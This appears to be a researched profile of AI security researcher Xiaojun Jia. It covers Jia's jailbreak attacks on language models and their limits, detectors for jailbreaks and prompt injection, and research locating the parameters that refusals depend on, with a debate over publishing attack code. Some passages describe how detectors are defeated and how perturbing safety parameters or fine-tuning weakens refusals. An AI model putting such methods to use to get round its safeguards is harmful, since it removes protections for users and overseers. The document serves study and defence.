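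The older attack already succeeded on 92% to 98% of requests for three of the four models, so there was much room to improve only on Llama 2, where it succeeded on 54%. The main test also used just 50 requests, and a perfect score on 50 is compatible with a true success rate of about 94%.

The attack was much weaker on models whose parameters Jia and colleagues could not access. Of the jailbreaks they developed using one open model, 22% worked on GPT-3.5 and 4% on GPT-4, compared with 10% and 0% for the older attack. If this test used the same 50 requests, the 4% on GPT-4 is two successes.

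All four open models date from 2023, so the result is very weak evidence of how often the attack would succeed against a 2026 model. Developers have since had time to train against this kind of attack. Commercial services can also screen a model's inputs and outputs, and a test on the model alone doesn't measure that protection. Newer models may still be vulnerable, because attackers have also had time to improve their methods.

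### How much carried over

Jia presented the two periods as connected in two 2024 talks. The July talk was titled "An in-depth exploration from machine learning safety to large model safety", and the title of the October talk included the phrase "from adversarial to jailbreak attacks".

In work on both image classifiers and language models, Jia treated an attack as an optimization problem, and much of Jia's contribution was to reduce the computation needed to solve it. Fast adversarial training did this for image classifiers. In the jailbreak paper, Jia and colleagues cut the average number of search steps on Llama 2 from 510 to 55.

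But a faster attack had a different use in each case. In adversarial training the attack is part of the defence, so speeding up the attack speeds up the defence too. In the jailbreak paper, Jia and colleagues did not train a model on the jailbreaks they found or propose a defence, although they hoped in their impact statement that others would build better defences. Someone could use a faster attack to produce training data for a safer model, but it would be just as useful to a person who wanted the harmful answers.

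The paper's references also suggest that transferability is the closer link. Two of the 55 are to Jia's own work: the survey and the February 2024 attack on image generators. None is to Jia's papers on adversarial training. Jia and colleagues cite the survey for possible remedies when discussing their attack's weak transfer.

Jia's work on attacks began before NTU. Throughout the doctorate, Jia published attacks without accompanying defences, including the 2020 watermark attack and a 2022 paper on fooling object detectors. Defence was Jia's main line of work in Beijing, but the first jailbreak paper grew out of the research on attacks.

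## What has Jia worked on since 2025, and what has Jia said about its purpose?

Since 2025 Jia has co-written more papers on attacks than on defences. The one sample small enough to check paper by paper had seven on attacks and three on defences. Jia says the purpose of publishing attacks is to help others build better safeguards. Defenders do use published attacks, but that doesn't settle whether releasing working code with each new one is wise.

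### Seven attacks and three defences

The sample is the 13 entries for 2025 and 2026 on the ACL Anthology's author page for Xiaojun Jia. They cover 12 papers, because one attack appears at both a workshop and a conference.

| Subject | Papers | Jia's place among the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on models that take images and text | 3 | Last on all three |
| Attacks on systems that look up documents before answering | 2 | Second of four; third of eight |
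| Attack on the availability of language-model services | 1 | Fifth of seven |
| Attack on how language models follow their users' requests | 1 | Third of eight |
| Defences for language models | 3 | Third of six; fifth of nine; fifth of seven |
| Inferring whether a model learned from a given person's data | 1 | Last of three |
| Protein models | 1 | Last of eight |

The privacy paper could count as an eighth attack, since its method can expose personal information. The method would also let people check whether a company had used their data.

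The wider field has also produced more attacks than defences. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched the jailbreak literature and found 116 distinct attacks and 63 defences, a ratio of a little under two to one. Jia's ratio is a little over two to one, but reclassifying one paper from attack to defence would put it below the field's.

Judging by author order, Jia seems to have had more say in the attack papers than in the defence papers. In this field, the first author usually does most of the work, and the last is often the senior researcher who directed it. Jia is first author on none of the 12 papers, last on three attack papers, and in the middle on all three defence papers. Jia's homepage also lists two papers dated 2025 with Jia as first author, and both present attacks.

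The protein paper differs in subject from Jia's other work but is almost certainly by the same person. *Linear Fitness Subspace in Protein Language Models Enables Sample-Efficient Directed Evolution* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a protein model to pick promising mutations from a small number of measurements. It lists Jia at NTU's College of Computing and Data Science and cites an earlier paper on language-model reasoning that the same first author wrote with Jia, Yang Liu and Tianlin Li. It is unlikely that two researchers called Xiaojun Jia at the same university both worked with this first author.

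The sample leaves out most of Jia's work. The news items on Jia's homepage announce 28 accepted papers in 2025, and only five were for the ACL and EMNLP conferences, which the Anthology covers. The other 23 went to computer-vision, machine-learning, security and other venues, including four to the vision conference ICCV and five to AAAI. Jia describes most of these only as being on the "security" of some kind of model, which could mean either attack or defence. Of the six with clearer descriptions, three are attacks, one is a jailbreak defence, and two help owners prove that someone has copied their model or dataset. Jia's overall output may therefore be more balanced than the sample.

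### Free Jailbreak Detection

Most jailbreak detectors need a second model or several extra runs of the model they protect. In *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) looked for a signal in what the model already computes when it replies. A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible token a probability. Chen and colleagues noticed that the highest probability for the first token was often lower after a jailbreak than after an ordinary prompt. They think this is because a jailbreak either creates a conflict between the model's training to be helpful and its training to refuse, or uses a form of request that the safety training didn't cover.

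Their detector works as follows:

1. Put a short encouraging instruction, such as a reminder that the model is a good assistant, in front of the user's prompt.
2. Run the model as usual and read its raw scores for the first token.
3. Divide the scores by a number called the temperature, then convert them to probabilities.
4. If the highest probability is below a set threshold, flag the prompt as a jailbreak. Otherwise, let the reply continue.

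The temperature matters because some models are nearly certain of their first token whatever the prompt. Chen and colleagues give an example with three possible tokens, which score 10, 9 and 1 for prompt A and 10, 8 and 8 for prompt B. At a temperature of 1, the highest probability is 0.73 for A and 0.79 for B. At a temperature of 2, it is 0.62 for A and 0.58 for B, so A's is now higher. B's falls more because both of its other tokens have scores close to the top one, and Chen and colleagues found that jailbreaks tend to resemble B.

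They measured success by AUC, which here is the chance that a random ordinary prompt gets a higher confidence than a random jailbreak. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. In the main tests, on six open models and four groups of attacks, the detector scored between 0.75 and 0.99 and beat three rival detectors in 23 of 24 comparisons. Processing a set of prompts took 394 seconds without a detector, 396 with this one, and between 405 and 1,568 with the rivals.

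The observation behind the method is less reliable than these results. On the model Vicuna-13B, without the added instruction, the AUC against one automated attack was 0.05, meaning the model was nearly always *more* confident after a jailbreak. Adding the instruction raised the AUC to 0.94, so in this case the method depended almost entirely on the instruction.

The detector also fails against an attacker who knows about it and has access to the model's parameters. On Vicuna-7B, such an attack reduced the AUC to 0.48, no better than guessing. When attacks of this kind were made on other models and transferred to Vicuna-7B, the detector's AUC was about 0.9. ComDefend, Jia's first defence for image classifiers, also did much worse once attackers took it into account. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping the detector secret, but they have published the method and the code, so an operator could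 hide only whether it uses the detector and with what settings.

AUC is also a poor guide to the false-alarm rate at the threshold an operator would choose. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025), by another team, presents a similar detector that reads the first five tokens. It caught more than 93% of attacks but also flagged just under 12% of harmless prompts. Blocking that many would make a public chatbot very annoying to use.

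### InstruCoT

In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into text that a model reads, such as a web page the model looks up for a user. The user may have no part in the attack. In *Know Thy Enemy* (2026), Chang, Li and colleagues trained models to detect such instructions. Several of these researchers had developed one of the attacks on document look-up systems with Jia in 2025.

Chang and colleagues first used GPT-4.1 to write injected instructions that divert the model from its task, ask for private information, or ask for harmful content. They made some stray far from the operator's standing instructions and others only slightly, because slight deviations are harder to spot. They placed the injected instructions in the user's message, in outside data, in both, or on their own.

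Next, they had GPT-4.1 write out the reasoning for each example in three stages. It listed every instruction in the text, judged whether each conflicted with the operator's instructions, and decided which to follow. They did the same for clean examples so the models wouldn't learn to refuse everything. Finally, they trained four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to write this reasoning before each answer.

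The table gives the average percentage of attacks that the models resisted.

| Threat | No defence | Trained without the reasoning | InstruCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverting the model | 11.4 | 56.8 | 92.5 |
| Leaking private information | 50.8 | 82.3 | 98.0 |
| Producing harmful content | 56.4 | 83.5 | 90.9 |

The reasoning helps most against the first threat, where it adds about 36 points. An instruction to change the subject looks harmless by itself, so a model must compare it with the assigned task to detect the problem. The weakest result was 70.3%, against a recent attack that blends the injected instruction into the surrounding text.

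The models also take longer to answer because they write out their reasoning first. The test instructions were new but covered the same three threats as the training data, so the results don't show how well the method would handle other threats.

### Expected Safety Impact

Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, asked which of a model's billions of parameters its refusals depend on. They found them in five steps:

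1. Give the model harmful requests and collect its replies.
2. Have a second model, the judge, estimate the probability that each reply is safe. The average is the safety score, S.
3. Compute the gradient of S for each parameter, which is how fast S would change if that parameter moved.
4. Estimate each parameter's standard deviation, σ, as a guide to how far it is likely to move in further training.
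5. Multiply the two and rank the parameters by the result:

ESI(θᵢ) = |σ(θᵢ) · ∂S/∂θᵢ|

A parameter with a gradient of 0.2 and a σ of 0.01 would score 0.002. One with a gradient of 0.05 but a σ of 0.1 would score 0.005 and rank higher, because it is likely to move much further.

The third step has the same difficulty as LAS-AT, Jia's 2022 training method, because a reply is a series of separate token choices and has no gradient. Qi and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing each chosen token with a smooth blend of all possible tokens.

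To check the ranking, they added random noise to the top 1% of parameters in a safety-trained version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The attack success rate on a standard set of harmful requests rose from 15.3% to 59.1%. It rose to only 15.6% when they added noise to a random 1% of parameters, and to 37.6% when they chose the parameters with the best of four earlier ranking methods.

Qi and colleagues then used it to make models safer. They took three models that had no explicit safety training and updated only the top 1% of weights, for 100 training steps. Attack success fell by more than 50% in every test. The relative falls ranged from 66% to 93%, or 34 to 65 percentage points. For Llama 3 8B, one of the two training sets lowered the rate from 41.2% to 5.2%. (The paper's text gives 9.1% for what appears to be the same test.)

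A fall of over 50% is less impressive than it sounds, because these models started with almost no safeguards. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that uses little compute, also cut the same Llama model's figure by more than half, to 18.4%. The better evidence for the method is that it beat LoRA and the other alternatives in every comparison.

The ranking can also protect a model that already has safeguards. Training a model for a new job, even a harmless one such as sorting news stories, tends to weaken its refusals. Updating a random 10% of parameters raised attack success by 9 to 11 percentage points on the standard requests. Updating the 10% that ranked lowest for safety raised it by about 1 point at most, and performance on the new job was similar. In their abstract, Qi and colleagues say the loss of safety was within 1%, but it was about 2 points on a second, harder set of requests.

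### What Jia has said about the work

Jia's main written statement of purpose is in the 2024 jailbreak paper, where Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their method could produce harmful text and pose risks. They say their goal, like that of earlier attack papers, is to uncover weaknesses to guide work on better safeguards. They add that the models they attacked were open-weight. That was true of the four main targets, but they also tested whether the attacks transferred to the closed models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the statement, they don't mention warning any developer before publication.

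Jia spoke more about defence on 2 April 2025 at Black Hat Asia, a security conference in Singapore, during a one-day event described in Black Hat's *AI Summit* (2025). Jia lists the session as an invited talk, but Computer Weekly's *Are LLM firewalls the future of AI security?* (2025) describes it as a panel. An "LLM firewall" screens what goes into and comes out of a language model. Jia said that traditional firewalls protect networks and are "less effective in defending against LLM jailbreaking attacks", which exploit the model's own logic.

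Jia recommended three layers of protection: detecting malicious inputs, tuning the model, and filtering harmful outputs. Jia also acknowledged that it is hard to balance security with usability, and called for defences that adapt as attacks change. Of the three defence papers, Free Jailbreak Detection covers input detection and the other two cover model tuning, but none covers output filtering.

Much less is known about the two talks Jia gave in China in 2024, one at the World AI Conference in July and one at a gathering of white-hat (well-intentioned) hackers in October. Jia's homepage gives only their titles, which don't show what Jia thinks.

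No public statement by Jia on AI governance or long-term risk can be found. The July conference included a high-level meeting on governance, but the title of Jia's talk was about the security of machine learning and large models.

### Competitions and the dispute over publishing attacks

Jia has also helped run events where others look for weaknesses. Jia's homepage lists two from 2024 under "Organization": the Global Challenge for Safe and Secure LLMs in Singapore and the DataCon2024 Big Data Security Analysis Competition. Jia gives no details of the DataCon role.

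Contests like these produce many attacks, which organisers often publish. *Pushing the Limits of Safety* (2025) reports on a contest, with no known link to Jia, in which 86 teams attacked models that take images and text. Its organisers released the code and data and presented the results as guidance for stronger defences. Jia and colleagues also released the code for their 2024 attack.

The argument for publishing attacks is that developers can't fix weaknesses they don't know about. Published attacks also give everyone a common test. Without one, the inventors of a defence choose which attacks to try, which can make the defence look stronger than it is, as it did with ComDefend.

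The argument against releasing attack code is that it lets people run attacks they could not have devised themselves. A company can update its own chatbot, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so an attack on it keeps working for as long as someone has a copy. Jia and colleagues seem to present the openness of their target models as reassuring, but if this argument is right, releasing attacks on open models is harder to justify. The best reply is that anyone with a model's weights can remove its safeguards by retraining it, so a jailbreak gives them little extra. Tests by Qi and colleagues support this reply, because training on harmless data easily weakened the models' refusals.

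There is good evidence that defenders use published attacks. Chen and colleagues tested their detector on several, and Chang and colleagues tested theirs on seven published prompt injection methods. Mia and colleagues ran nine published jailbreaks against various defences on two recent small models.

It is less clear that the weaknesses then get fixed. Mia and colleagues found that newer models refuse plainly harmful requests more reliably but can still be jailbroken. The benefit of a defence depended heavily on the model and the attack. In systems that plan and use tools, a defence could block the harmful final answer but leave the earlier steps unsafe.

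Evidence on misuse is much harder to get, since people who use a jailbreak to do harm have no reason to report it. The benefits of publishing attacks are therefore easier to document than the harms, so a long list of defence papers citing attacks doesn't show that publication did more good than harm.

The evidence is also stronger for publishing attacks in general than for releasing code for every improvement. Chen and colleagues defeated their own detector with an attack based on an older method, although the faster version from Jia's 2024 paper had been public for over a year when their paper appeared.

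Defence papers can help attackers too, so withholding only the attack papers wouldn't remove the problem. Qi and colleagues released code that finds the parameters a model's refusals depend on, and their noise test shows how much damage someone could do by targeting them.
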